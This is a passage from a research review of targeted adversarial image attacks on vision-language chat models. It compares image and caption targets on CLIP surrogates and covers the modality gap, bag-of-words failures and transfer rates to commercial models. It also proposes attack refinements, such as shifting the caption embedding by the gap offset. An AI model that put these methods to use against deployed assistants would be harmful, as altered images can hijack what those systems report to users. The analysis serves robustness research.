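### What a caption target leaves in the image

The image encoder may be partly responsible for the failure. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) altered photographs to bring their embeddings closer to the text embedding of a different object's name, then tested whether an unrelated classifier would detect that object. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs, not on matching images with text. They measured the rise in its evidence for the target and subtracted the average rise for 16 randomly chosen objects, so that general confusion would not count as success. For calibration, they blended photographs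 half and half with real pictures of the target and obtained a reference value of 5.37.

On ordinary CLIP, the caption target reached only about 0.8, even at a budget of 64, eight times the usual one. The caption score did not predict which images had worked, since the correlation across images between the rise in the score and the rise in the classifier's evidence was between −0.04 and 0. Optimising harder raised the similarity to the target caption from at most 0.49 to as much as 0.63, but the classifier detected no more of the target than before.

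The same attack did far better on versions of CLIP given extra training to resist adversarial images. On one of these, TeCoA, it reached 5.24 at the same budget, almost as much as the half-and-half blend. The correlation between caption score and evidence was also positive in these versions, between 0.24 and 0.51.

This complicates the answer that the text encoder is at fault. A text embedding can evidently be a usable target if the image encoder responds mainly to features that other models also recognise. With ordinary CLIP, the optimiser seems to have too many shortcuts that raise the similarity without adding much that other models recognise as the target. Yang and Zhou tested no picture targets, so optimising towards a picture on ordinary CLIP might add just as little recognisable content. They also measured recognition by a very different kind of network, whereas most of the chat models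 in the earlier comparisons use relatives of CLIP, which may well share some of its shortcuts.

### What the extra detail in a picture is worth

A target image for the caption "a sink and mirror in a corner" also supplies details that the caption leaves out, such as tiles. These details might help the attack by giving it definite shapes and textures to aim for, or they might waste part of the perturbation budget.

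In Shayegani and colleagues' main comparison, a picture of printed words did as well as a picture of the object they name, so most of the image target's advantage there can't have come from visual detail. But a yes-or-no success rate may miss some of what detail contributes. Automatic toxicity classifiers gave LLaMA-Adapter V2's answers higher scores on all four measures when the target was a picture of the object than when it was a picture of words (20.2 against 12.7 on one measure), although the judges had found nearly equal shares of harmful answers. Pictures combining the object and its name scored highest on all four measures, and their average success rate was two to three points above that of either part alone.

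Zhao and colleagues got comparable results from generated pictures and real MS-COCO photographs. A generated picture and a photograph of the same scene share what the caption mentions but differ in almost everything else, so the result suggests that which incidental details a picture contains matters little. However, they give no figures for this comparison, so we can't tell how large a difference they would still have called comparable.

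An attacker can also use several pictures of the same caption. Wang, Luo and colleagues generate a pool of them, keep the ones closest to the caption according to CLIP, and maximise a weighted sum of the similarities to the pictures p₁ to p_K, with weights w₁ to w_K that add up to 1. Because the dot product is linear,

Σₖ wₖ f(x_adv)·f(pₖ) = f(x_adv)·Σₖ wₖ f(pₖ)

which means that pulling an image toward five pictures at once is the same as pulling it toward the average of their embeddings. Green tiles that appear in one picture out of five count for about a fifth as much in the average, while the sink and the mirror, which should appear in all five, keep their full weight. (The weights favour pictures that fit the caption better, but at the setting used in the experiments they are almost equal.) The average is therefore closer to the bare content of the caption than any one picture is, and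 it still comes entirely from the image encoder.

This helped somewhat. On UniDiffuser, the response score rose from 0.742 with one picture to 0.771 with five. It fell slightly with more, which they attribute to the added pictures being less relevant. Their attack also pulled the image toward the caption and matched the encoder's intermediate layers throughout, so the gain doesn't come from a plain image target.

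A simpler version of the attack, with only the caption and the five pictures, succeeded more often than an ordinary image target with a single picture. The success rates were 83.2% against 72.1% on UniDiffuser, 83.3% against 82.8% on BLIP-2 and 66.1% against 61.0% on LLaVA. Some of that improvement may be due to the caption, but even if none of it is, a single picture already provided most of the benefit on all three models.

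Real photographs can serve the same purpose. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, start with one target photograph and add a few similar ones retrieved from MS-COCO. Earlier attacks varied the target by cropping it at random, which can cut out the main object and leave only background. Adding similar photographs also varies the target but is less likely to lose the main object.

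In a reduced version of the attack, dropping the extra photographs lowered the success rate from 44% to 32% on GPT-6 Luna and from 57% to 49% on GPT-6 Astra. I would be cautious about these differences if they were the only evidence, because each figure comes from 100 image pairs and the full attack scored 58% on GPT-6 Luna in this test but 76% in another.

Using anywhere from one to five extra photographs made little difference. They mention that an attacker could generate the extra pictures instead of retrieving them, but didn't compare the two.

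Zhao, Li and colleagues ran Wang, Luo and colleagues' attack on three commercial models, where it succeeded on only 1% to 3% of images. The original generated pictures had not been released, so Zhao, Li and colleagues used the target photograph itself instead. Their result is therefore little evidence about generated pictures.

There is also weak evidence that detail helps if the attack introduces it gradually. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) describes an attack that matches a coarse version of the target picture first and finer versions later, and reports better transfer than seven earlier methods. The attack also matches intermediate layers of the encoder, so the improvement may not come from gradual detail alone.

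## How does the gap between image and text embeddings weaken a caption target?

The experiment with written words suggested that a text encoder's output is a poor target for an image, and Shayegani and colleagues attributed this to the modality gap. It isn't obvious why the gap should matter so much to an attack, since CLIP matches ordinary photographs to captions very well despite it.

### The size of the gap

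In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first described the gap between image and text embeddings. They embedded 5,000 MS-COCO photographs and their captions with CLIP and found that the average image embedding was 0.82 away from the average caption embedding. Since every embedding has length 1, no two can be more than 2 apart.

The other common measure is the average cosine between an image and its own caption, which Eslami and de Melo put at about 0.22. The two measures are related. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so a cosine of 0.22 means a squared distance of 1.56. The constant offset between the groups accounts for 0.82², or 0.67, of that. So a little under half of the mismatch between a photograph and its caption is the same for every pair, and the rest varies from pair to pair. (This is a rough estimate, because the two measurements used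 different collections of pairs.)

The constant part of the gap is concentrated in a few of the numbers that make up an embedding. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) found that most of these numbers have similar averages for images and texts, while a few differ enormously, and that two numbers were enough to tell every image embedding from every text embedding.

The size of the gap also depends on how the model was trained. When Eslami and de Melo trained CLIP from scratch on 12 million pairs, the average cosine was 0.38–0.47, depending on the test images. It rose to 0.54–0.62 when the two encoders shared most of their weights, and to 0.62–0.67 when the loss also pushed images with different content apart.

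### Why training leaves a gap

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to before training. A neural network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, a standard image network, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two photographs was 0.99. Different random weights produce different cones, so the embeddings from CLIP's two encoders start in separate parts of the space.

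Training then fails to bring them together. When Liang and colleagues moved a trained CLIP model's image and text embeddings toward each other, the loss went up. The effect depended on the temperature τ, a number in CLIP's loss that falls to 0.01 during training. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss.

Researchers trained CLIP on MS-COCO from two starting points to see how much each cause contributes to the gap. With the usual random start, the gap was 1.19 before training and 1.30 after. When they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, it was 0.04 before training and 0.75 after. Training alone therefore produced more than half of the usual gap.

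Two later papers ran the experiment without text. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) trained two image encoders to match identical photographs, starting with no gap. The loss fell to zero, but a simple classifier could then perfectly separate the two encoders' embeddings. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) trained two encoders with the same starting weights on differently distorted views of handwritten digits. The gap was 0.75 at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09.

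Mager and colleagues also explain why temperature matters. If some other caption is closer to an image than its own caption is, the loss for that image at a low temperature is approximately

(highest similarity to any caption − similarity to its own caption) / τ

The encoders can reduce this by ranking the captions correctly. If they can't, they can still reduce it by making all the similarities nearly equal. The captions then end up at about the same distance from the image, which amounts to a gap.

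Schrodi and colleagues think the main cause of the gap is that images contain more information than captions. The image doesn't show which parts of the scene the caption mentions, so the image encoder can't match the caption's embedding closely, and the loss can fall further only by pushing mismatched pairs apart. They tested this with synthetic pictures of digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. The gap shrank as the captions listed more of the attributes, and with complete captions it closed even when it was large at the start of training. Cutting captions to half or a quarter of their length widened the gap on 12 million real image-caption pairs.

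*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) treats these as competing explanations and adds mismatched training pairs and insufficient training. Most of them seem compatible to me. Making all the similarities nearly equal helps only if some pairs are impossible to rank correctly, and incomplete captions guarantee that some are. In a small simulation by Liang and colleagues, the force that kept the two groups apart disappeared once they removed the mismatched pairs. Fahim and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with this, since their encoders received identical images and ranked them perfectly. But their gap was only 0.06, compared with 0.66 on the same measure for a CLIP model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

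For an attacker, the gap is a fixed property of the surrogate. A longer target caption probably won't close it, because the captions used in training determined where the text encoder places its output.

The direction of the gap matters as well as its size. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the loss affects two tight, well-separated groups of embeddings. Training first flattens each group along the line between them. If the matching is balanced, so that no caption attracts more than its share of images, the pull of each embedding's partner and the push of all the others then cancel out along that line. Training then aligns images with texts only in the remaining directions, which leaves a constant offset at right angles to the directions that distinguish one scene from another. This is only approximately true in real models.

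The offset between image and text embeddings doesn't affect how CLIP ranks captions for an image, because it contributes the same amount to the image's similarity with each caption. But a caption-target attack maximises the similarity with a single caption, and moving the image's embedding along the offset increases that similarity without changing what the image depicts.

### Caption targets score higher than real pictures

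Zhao and colleagues' image-caption scores on ViT-B/32 show the effect, and the four other surrogates they tested follow the same pattern. The table gives the average cosine between each image and the target caption, with the angle in brackets.

| Surrogate | Clean photograph | Generated picture of the caption | After image target | After caption target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.142 (82°) | 0.313 (72°) | 0.302 (72°) | 0.570 (55°) |
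| CLIP RN50 | 0.094 (85°) | 0.261 (75°) | 0.239 (76°) | 0.576 (55°) |
| BLIP | 0.138 (82°) | 0.286 (73°) | 0.277 (74°) | 0.679 (47°) |
| BLIP-2 | 0.037 (88°) | 0.302 (72°) | 0.294 (73°) | 0.502 (60°) |
| ALBEF | 0.063 (86°) | 0.098 (84°) | 0.091 (85°) | 0.451 (63°) |

(RN50 is a version of CLIP with a ResNet as its image encoder, and ALBEF is an older image-text model.)

On ViT-B/32, replacing an unrelated photograph with a picture of what the caption describes raises the score by 0.171. The image target raises it by almost the same amount, but the caption target raises it by 0.428. About 60% of that increase comes after the image has reached the score of a real picture of the scene. That part is unlikely to come from making the image look more like the scene to CLIP, because a real picture of the scene doesn't score that high.

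Scores near 0.57 are far above the normal range. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) used a larger CLIP model to score ten of the world's most famous paintings against their own titles. The scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.33, even though the model had very likely seen the paintings in training.

They then optimised a single image to match all ten titles. Starting from random pixels, it reached 0.54 or 0.55 on every title. A version that started from an existing picture, with a perturbation budget of 15, reached 0.45 to 0.49. A single image could not outscore the Mona Lisa, Guernica and The Starry Night on their own titles by depicting all three, so something that the ten titles have in common must account for much of the score.

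Part of it is probably the offset toward text in general, which would raise the similarity to every caption. The results include one caption that the optimisation didn't target, "Random noise image". The ten paintings had an average similarity of 0.15 to it, while the two optimised images had similarities of 0.24 and 0.22. This rise is much smaller than the rise in similarity to the titles. The rest may come from what the titles share, since all of them name a painting and its artist. However, a single untargeted caption is weak evidence.

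Another measurement suggests that the embedding leaves the region where photographs normally lie. When Freiberger and colleagues altered a picture within the budget of 15, the cosine between its embeddings before and after was only 0.29, although the two versions still looked alike. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 between MS-COCO photographs on CLIP's image encoder. The altered picture's embedding was therefore less similar to the original's than those of two random photographs are on average. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different images and probably different versions of CLIP.

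### A worked example

A small example shows how an offset can mislead an attack. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are chosen for convenience.

Take four directions at right angles to one another, each of length 1: m_I, which all images share; m_T, which all texts share; s₀, the content of the original photograph; and s, the content the attacker wants. Let

i₀ = 0.8 m_I + 0.6 s₀ (the original photograph)

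i₁ = 0.8 m_I + 0.6 s (the target picture)

t = 0.8 m_T + 0.6 s (the target caption)

All three vectors have length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The target picture and the caption have the same content, but their cosine similarity is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, close to the 0.313 that Zhao and colleagues measured.

Embeddings have to stay at length 1, so an attack can only move them along the surface of a sphere. The direction that raises the similarity to a target fastest is the target minus whatever part of it already points the same way as i₀. The caption has no such part, since the cosine between i₀ and t is 0. The first pull is therefore t itself:

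0.8 m_T + 0.6 s

Measured by squared length, 36% of this pull is in the content direction and 64% is in the direction that all texts share.

The cosine between i₀ and i₁ is 0.64, so the first pull toward the target picture is i₁ − 0.64 i₀, which gives

0.288 m_I − 0.384 s₀ + 0.6 s

Its squared length is 0.590, of which 0.507 (about 86%) is in the two content directions. Unlike the pull toward the caption, it also has a term that directly removes the old content.

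Now suppose the caption-target attack continues straight toward t. At first the photograph moves closer to the target picture, as its cosine with i₁ rises from 0.64 to a maximum of 0.73, where the image-caption score is 0.49. After that, it moves away from the target picture while the score keeps rising. At a score of 0.85, it is no closer to the target picture than the unaltered photograph was, and at a perfect match with the caption, its cosine with i₁ is only 0.36.

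The old content also disappears slowly. At a score of 0.57, the embedding has a component of 0.49 along s₀ and 0.34 along s, so it still contains more of the bird than of the bathroom. If an image-target attack reached i₁, the embedding would have a component of 0.6 along s and none along s₀, but its image-caption score would be only 0.36.

The example exaggerates the constant offset. Its image and text groups are 1.13 apart, but Liang and colleagues measured 0.82. With an offset of 0.82, the content share of the first pull becomes 66% for the caption and 83% for the picture, a much smaller difference. But then a picture and its caption would have a cosine of 0.66, far above anything measured on the original CLIP. A simple offset can reproduce either measurement but not both, because much of the real mismatch differs from pair to pair. The example also assumes that the attack can move the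 embedding equally easily in any direction, whereas a real attack can move it only in ways that small pixel changes allow.

### Is overfitting a separate cause?

Zhao and colleagues suggested that the caption target transfers poorly because of overfitting to the surrogate's peculiarities, but they didn't test this. The explanation based on the gap, which seems different, is that the altered image ends up in a region of embedding space where photographs don't occur, so whatever takes the embedding as input has never processed anything like it.

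Attacking a victim through its own image encoder can separate the two explanations. The surrogate and the victim then have the same peculiarities, so overfitting to the encoder should not hurt the attack. If caption targets still do worse than image targets, something other than overfitting must be weakening them.

The BLIP-2 results described earlier suggest that both causes are real. In Zhao and colleagues' original test, the image target had a much higher response score than the caption target. That lead almost vanished in later studies that attacked BLIP-2 through what was, or probably was, its own encoder, so much of the caption target's disadvantage seems to have come from the change of encoder. Some disadvantage remained, though. In two of those studies, the image target still had clearly higher success rates on both BLIP-2 and LLaVA.

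These comparisons have two weaknesses. First, they draw on different studies, which used different target captions and different ways of making the images. Second, a victim model with the same encoder may use the encoder's patch tokens instead of its global embedding. An image target might alter those tokens more usefully than a caption target does, for reasons unrelated to the gap.

Where the encoders do differ, the two explanations probably describe one process. Separately trained encoders should recognize sinks by similar features, because both learned from many pictures of sinks. Their training gives no similar reason to expect them to respond alike to the faint pixel patterns that move a photograph toward the text region, because no training photograph ended up there. An attack with a caption target has to rely on these patterns to score higher than a genuine picture. An attack with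 an image target doesn't, because at least one real picture has exactly the embedding it aims for.

Image targets can still lead to overfitting, as Wang, Luo and colleagues' warning about relying on a single picture implies. The perturbation also doesn't look like a faint copy of the target. When Zhao and colleagues showed captioning models the perturbation by itself, the captions had nothing to do with the target text. Both attacks evidently use patterns that mean nothing to a person, but they differ in how far they have to push those patterns.

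Yang and Zhou found that caption targets do much better on versions of CLIP trained to resist adversarial images. Unless that training also closed the gap, a gap alone can't be enough to ruin a caption target. The finding suggests that the image encoder must also be fragile enough for small, meaningless changes to move a photograph's embedding out of its normal region.

### What happens when the gap is narrowed?

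The most direct test would be to narrow the gap and see whether the caption target's disadvantage shrinks. Freiberger and colleagues came closest to this. They optimised images to match 25 ImageNet class names at once on CLIP ViT-L/14, then counted how many genuine pictures of those classes scored lower than the optimised image. Then they moved all image embeddings a quarter of the way toward the average text embedding, and all text embeddings a quarter of the way toward the average image embedding, which halves the offset between the two averages.

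| How the image was made | Original CLIP | Gap halved | Made anew with the gap halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random pixels | 99.9% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| From an existing picture, budget 15 | 99.8% | 1.9% | 44.6% |
| With an image generator, without gradients | 97.9% | 1.3% | 38.6% |

The first two columns of percentages show how often the original images beat genuine pictures. The collapse from nearly 100% to between 1% and 3% tells us something about where those images were. Write d for the average image embedding minus the average text embedding, and λ for the fraction of it by which each group moves. Before the vectors are scaled back to length 1, the new similarity between image x and caption t is

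(x − λd)·(t + λd) = x·t + λ x·d − λ d·t − λ²|d|²

The last two terms are the same for every image, so only λ x·d changes how images compare with one another. This term is larger for images that lie further from the text side. Genuine pictures gain from it, while the optimised images gain less or lose. (Scaling back to length 1 works in the same direction.) The optimised images must therefore have lain well toward the texts, as the gap explanation predicts.

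The last column is more relevant to an attacker, who can adapt to the change. When Freiberger and colleagues made new images for the altered model, these still beat 39% to 63% of genuine pictures. So halving the gap made the attack considerably less effective but didn't stop it. This fits with the gap being one of several causes, although half of it was still there to exploit. *FoCLIP* (2025), another study of images with inflated scores, also describes the gap as a very likely source of the weakness, based on earlier research.

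We can't carry these percentages over to caption targets on chat models. Freiberger and colleagues matched many captions at once, which probably favours whatever all captions share. They got poor results with budgets of 10 or less, and most caption-target attacks use a budget of 8. They also attacked CLIP itself and didn't compare the results with an image target or a chat model.

Chowers and colleagues studied how the gap affects robustness more generally. They proved that if the offset between image and text embeddings is at right angles to the content, moving one group toward the other leaves CLIP's predictions on clean inputs unchanged and makes them less sensitive to random noise. Narrowing the gap helps because noise in two caption embeddings tilts the boundary between them, and a given tilt is more likely to put an image on the wrong side the further the image lies from the captions.

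Their experiments agree with the theory. Narrowing the gap made several models more stable against random noise in the text embeddings and against rounding the embeddings to fewer possible values. It also made the models more accurate on multiple-choice questions about images when the answers were reworded. Accuracy on the unaltered inputs stayed the same. Earlier attempts to close the gap after training had often reduced accuracy. Chowers and colleagues avoided this by first removing any part of the shift that overlapped with the content of the captions.

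None of this was tested against adversarial images, which are chosen to do damage and may behave quite differently from random noise. The correction would also not protect a chat model, because it adjusts embeddings after the encoders have produced them, for comparing images with captions, and a chat model makes no such comparison. It leaves the image encoder, which the attack exploits, unchanged.

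A search for a study that narrowed the gap and then repeated the comparison between image and caption targets found none. The simplest version would add the offset d to the target caption's embedding before the attack begins, so that the attack pulls the photograph toward g(c) + d instead of g(c). The words and the text encoder would stay the same. In the worked example, the moved caption would coincide exactly with the target picture, and the image target's advantage would vanish. (Subtracting the similarity to a second, unwanted caption is another way to cancel what all captions share.)

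I expect the moved caption to recover only part of the difference in practice, because the constant offset is less than half of the mismatch between an image and its caption, and image and text embeddings are also arranged differently. Schrodi and colleagues compared how CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings rank the neighbours of each class, using a measure that is 0 for identical orders and 1 for reversed ones. It was 0.34 for a set of ten classes but about 0.50, the value for two random orders, for sets of a hundred. A moved caption would land among the image embeddings, but perhaps not very near those of the photographs it describes.

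A stronger test would use a surrogate trained to have a small gap. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO with a loss that occasionally compares images with other images and texts with other texts, so that moving the two groups apart no longer lowers the loss. Replacing 1% of the comparisons in this way reduced the gap from 0.88 to 0.12. With or without the change, the model found the right caption for an image on the first try 75.8% of the time. If caption targets computed on such a model still transferred much worse than image targets, the gap could not be the main reason for their failure.

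## Does CLIP lose relations between objects only when it compares images with text?

Earlier research had found that models like CLIP treat a caption as a bag of words, registering the words but hardly how they fit together. Zhao and colleagues therefore doubted that image-text similarity was dependable enough to optimise, which gave them a reason to try image targets even before they compared them with caption targets. Later work has looked at whether the failure to register how words fit together comes from the image encoder, the text encoder or only the comparison between them.

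### The bag-of-words finding

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether models can tell "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". They cropped photographs to show two objects and paired each one with a correct caption and one with the objects swapped. The model had to rate the correct caption as more similar to the image, so guessing would score 50%. A second test swapped attributes, turning "the crouched cat and the open door" into "the open cat and the crouched door". Together, the two tests had more than 52,000 cases.

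CLIP scored 63% on relations and 62% on attributes. BLIP scored 88% on attributes, but it gave a probability of 81% to a caption in which the grass eats the horse. Even CLIP's modest scores may overstate its ability, because many swapped captions are absurd and a model could reject them without using the image.

CLIP's training does little to teach it relations between objects. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in a standard collection of captions, most models still matched captions to images almost as well as before. CLIP is trained to do this kind of matching, and a training batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order. Fine-tuning CLIP with word-swapped captions as extra wrong answers, along with similar-looking images, raised its score to 81% on relations and 71% on attributes.

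### What each encoder keeps

In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) examined CLIP's image and text encoders separately using linear probes. These are simple classifiers that predict one fact from weighted sums of an embedding's numbers. For each kind of object, they trained one probe to predict the object's colour from the image embedding and another to predict it from the text embedding. They left CLIP unchanged and tested the probes on scenes with combinations of coloured objects that were absent from the training data.

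| Scenes | CLIP picks the right caption | Probe reads colour from image | Probe reads colour from text | Right caption after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR | 53% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

(CLEVR shows coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, and the other two sets show pairs of animals. In PUG:SPAR an animal's colour depends on which side it is on, so the researchers built PUG:SPARE to remove that shortcut.)

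CLIP was close to guessing when it chose between a caption and its colour-swapped version, yet probes showed that both its encoders had recorded which colour belonged to which object. A probe that identified both colours in a CLEVR scene but could not match them to objects would be right about 56% of the time, which makes this a better baseline than the 12% expected from guessing any colour. As a stricter control, the researchers trained encoders only to list the colours present, and probes on these reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Probes on CLIP's encoders beat these controls by 30 points for images and 15 for text, so the evidence is stronger for the image encoder.

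The realignment multiplies every text embedding by a matrix A, so that the similarity becomes

f(x) · A g(c)

The researchers trained only the matrix A, using swapped captions as wrong answers. Training it on MS-COCO raised CLIP's scores on Yuksekgonul and colleagues' tests from 63% to 82% for relations and from 63% to 69% for attributes, about as much as fine-tuning the whole model. Without the swapped captions, CLIP scored 59% for relations and 64% for attributes. The matrix also lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming the main object in ImageNet photographs from 56% to 46%.

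The realignment results also suggest that this failure is distinct from the modality gap. On CLEVR, caption accuracy rose from 58% to 95% even though the gap widened slightly, so CLIP can learn to match colours to objects across the two encoders without narrowing the gap.

Relations between objects are a harder case than colours. A matrix trained on attributes left CLIP's accuracy on a test of spatial relations at 31%, and training on spatial captions raised it only to 54%. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) tested ten encoders on left and right. On clean photographs of two objects, linear probes on the global embedding identified which object was on the left in 65% to 94% of cases, while captions identified it only at chance. A search through a million captions found a pair that worked for only one of the ten encoders. On cluttered photographs, however, the probes'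 accuracy fell to between 48% and 53%, so the global embedding of a busy scene apparently doesn't record left and right in a form that a linear probe can read.

The text encoder has a similar weakness. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) swapped the subject and object in short captions, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat". A probe on CLIP's text encoder could tell originals from swapped versions only 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This is hard to reconcile with the matrix's 82% on relations, since a matrix can't restore information that the text embedding lacks. Training data may explain part of the difference, because the probe was trained on about a thousand pairs of captions and the matrix on all of MS-COCO's training captions. The matrix may also have learned to reject absurd captions regardless of the image.

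CLIP loses the link between a colour and its object mainly when it compares images with text, but each encoder loses many relations between objects.

### One caption followed through

Suppose the target caption c is "a red lion and a blue zebra", and let c′ be "a blue lion and a red zebra". Write m for the average of their two text embeddings and b for half the difference, g(c) minus g(c′). The caption target then splits into two parts:

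f(x_adv)·g(c) = f(x_adv)·m + f(x_adv)·b

The vector m contains what the captions share (red, blue, a lion and a zebra), and b contains what distinguishes them. CLIP scores c above c′ exactly when an image's similarity to b is positive, and on PUG:SPARE this test picked the right caption only half the time. Pulling a photograph toward b therefore raises the score without associating red with the lion. If the attack transfers, the victim model should mention both animals and both colours but pair them correctly only about half the time.

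An image target uses a picture of a red lion and a blue zebra, whose embedding records which color belongs to which animal. An attack that gets close enough to that embedding should carry over the pairing, provided the picture is correct. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that image generators with a CLIP text encoder, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, often get the relations in a prompt wrong. An attacker can see that a generated lion is blue and discard the picture, but can't see a fault in a caption's embedding.

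The attacker could also pull the photograph toward A g(c) instead of g(c). If the bag-of-words explanation is right, this should improve the colours, but probably only for familiar combinations. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained a matrix on scenes from an earlier study by Lewis and colleagues, who kept certain pairs, such as brown cubes, out of the training set. That matrix was right only 1.29% of the time, and the CLIP model that Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned on those scenes was right only 0.25% of the time.

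How close an image-target attack has to get to its target depends on how much of the embedding encodes the pairing of colours with animals. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, approximated the embeddings of two-animal scenes as sums of parts. Using separate parts for colours and animals explained up to 84% of the variation among text embeddings and 71% among image embeddings. Using one part for each coloured animal explained up to 92% and 84%, so the pairing accounted for roughly another tenth of the variation. The estimate for images depends heavily on the method. When the sums ignored each animal's position, separate colours and animals explained 30% of the variation, and whole coloured animals explained 75%.

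If the pairing of colours with objects accounts for only a small part of the embedding, an attack can get close to its target without reproducing the pairing. Suppose the target picture and a copy with the colours swapped have a cosine similarity of 0.95. An attack that reaches a similarity of only 0.90 with the target could still be closer to the swapped copy.

However, the bag-of-words finding can't explain most of the caption target's failure. A model that ignores word order still responds to the words, so an attack on it should at least produce the right objects, even if the relations between them are wrong. Caption targets often fail to produce the objects at all. Yang and Zhou used the names of single objects as targets, which involve no relations between objects, and attacks on ordinary CLIP still put little of the target into the image.

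### Can an attacker rely on similarities between images?

Image targets may have their own weakness, because CLIP's loss never compares two images. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross the Gap* that this makes similarities between images unreliable, a problem they call intra-modal misalignment. Two photographs of dogs can be equally close to the caption "a photo of a dog" but far from each other.

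They showed this with photographs of dogs and cats, after removing those that CLIP matched or ranked wrongly when given a caption. They then used each dog photograph to search for the others. If there were R other dog photographs to find, on average about 27% of the top R results were cats.

The main test converted the query image into a text embedding, a step called modality inversion. Modality inversion starts with the phrase "a photo of" followed by an invented word, which is a list of numbers. Over 150 steps, the method adjusts these numbers to bring the phrase's text embedding closer to the image's embedding. The search then uses this text embedding in place of the image's.

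Inversion improved the results on most of 15 image collections. Mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant images rank near the top, rose from 39.2 to 41.2 on CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 52.0 to 55.3 on ViT-L/14. The inverted embeddings were worse than the originals for matching images with class names, and accuracy on ViT-B/32 fell from 61.9% to 56.4%. Inversion therefore seems to help only when it replaces a comparison between two images with one between an image and a text. It also made almost no difference on SLIP, which is trained to compare images with each other as well as with text.

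Mistretta and colleagues also inverted captions, by adjusting a few invented image patches until the image encoder's output approached a caption's embedding. This is much like a caption-target attack with no starting photograph and no perturbation budget. The resulting embeddings were better than the original text embeddings at finding other captions of the same scene (40.6 against 37.7), so they must have kept much of the caption's content. But the researchers used at most four distinct patches, because with many more the output could match the caption almost perfectly and move into the region that text embeddings occupy. An attack on a 224 by 224 image can adjust about 150,000 colour values, and although each can change only slightly, together they may move the output into that region too.

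Herzog and Wang (2026) dispute the diagnosis in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*. One caption doesn't determine an image's embedding, but training compares each image with many captions. Similarities to 512 linearly independent captions completely determine an embedding of 512 numbers, and therefore its similarity to every other image. So similarities between images aren't arbitrary, but they could still be poor.

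Their experiments are more persuasive. On the full collection of dogs and cats, CLIP scored 87.1 at finding images of the same animal, while two versions of DINO, a model trained on images alone, scored 81.8 and 84.3. The cats among the results are therefore weak evidence of a fault specific to CLIP. Two photographs of different animals may show a similar background or pose.

Herzog and Wang think inversion helps because a single invented word can't hold much beyond the main subject. They tested this by projecting image embeddings onto the directions in which phrases of the form "a photo of" plus a class name vary most, and comparing the images directly. On ViT-B/32, this scored 49.0, against 42.9 for inversion and 41.6 for the original embeddings. When the task was to find driving scenes with the same weather, where the background matters, the projection lowered the score by 2.3 points.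 They acknowledge that these results don't rule out misalignment.

Both sides' results are largely compatible with the probe results, because an embedding can contain the right information and still produce a bad ranking. A probe can rely mainly on the numbers that encode a lion's colour, while cosine similarity also counts those that encode the grass and the light.

Bad rankings also matter less to an attacker than to a search engine, because an attack only has to reach one embedding, while a search has to put thousands of images in the right order. If the altered photograph had exactly the same embedding as the target picture, anything computed from it would also be the same. Poor calibration matters when the attack stops short, since it may have matched the grass but not yet the lion's colour. If misalignment were the main influence on transfer, caption targets should have the advantage,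 but image targets did better in most direct comparisons.

### What attack studies have scored

No attack study seems to have compared image and caption targets on relations or attributes separately from objects. One question in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) is about the main object, and the victim's answer passes if it names the target. Cao and colleagues give an example in which their attack changes a house from brown to red, but the success rates in their comparison combine colours with other details. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) separately reports success rates of 71% to 89% on questions about relations, but its attack is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as a success.

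Testing the predictions would require pairs of captions like the two about the lion and the zebra. The victim would answer separate questions about which animals are present, what colour each is and which is on the left. The response score would be a poor substitute for these questions because it relies on CLIP text encoders. When Garg and Shani changed one relation in a caption of several sentences, for example from "on" to "beneath", the average cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.992, compared with 0.943 for a changed colour. Changing the relation would probably lower the similarity more in a short answer, but an answer that reversed the relation could still score almost as well as a correct one.

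## How does the part of the encoder that a model reads change the result?

Attacks with either image or caption targets usually optimize the encoder's global embedding, but many chat models use the patch tokens instead. An attack can therefore come very close to its target on the surrogate and still have little effect on the patch tokens that the victim model receives.

### What each victim takes in

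Most of these models use a vision transformer as their image encoder. It keeps one vector for each square of the image, called a patch token, and an extra vector, the class token, which collects information from all the squares. In every layer, a step called attention adds weighted sums of the vectors to each one. After the last layer, CLIP multiplies the class token by a learned matrix and scales the result to length 1 to get the global embedding.

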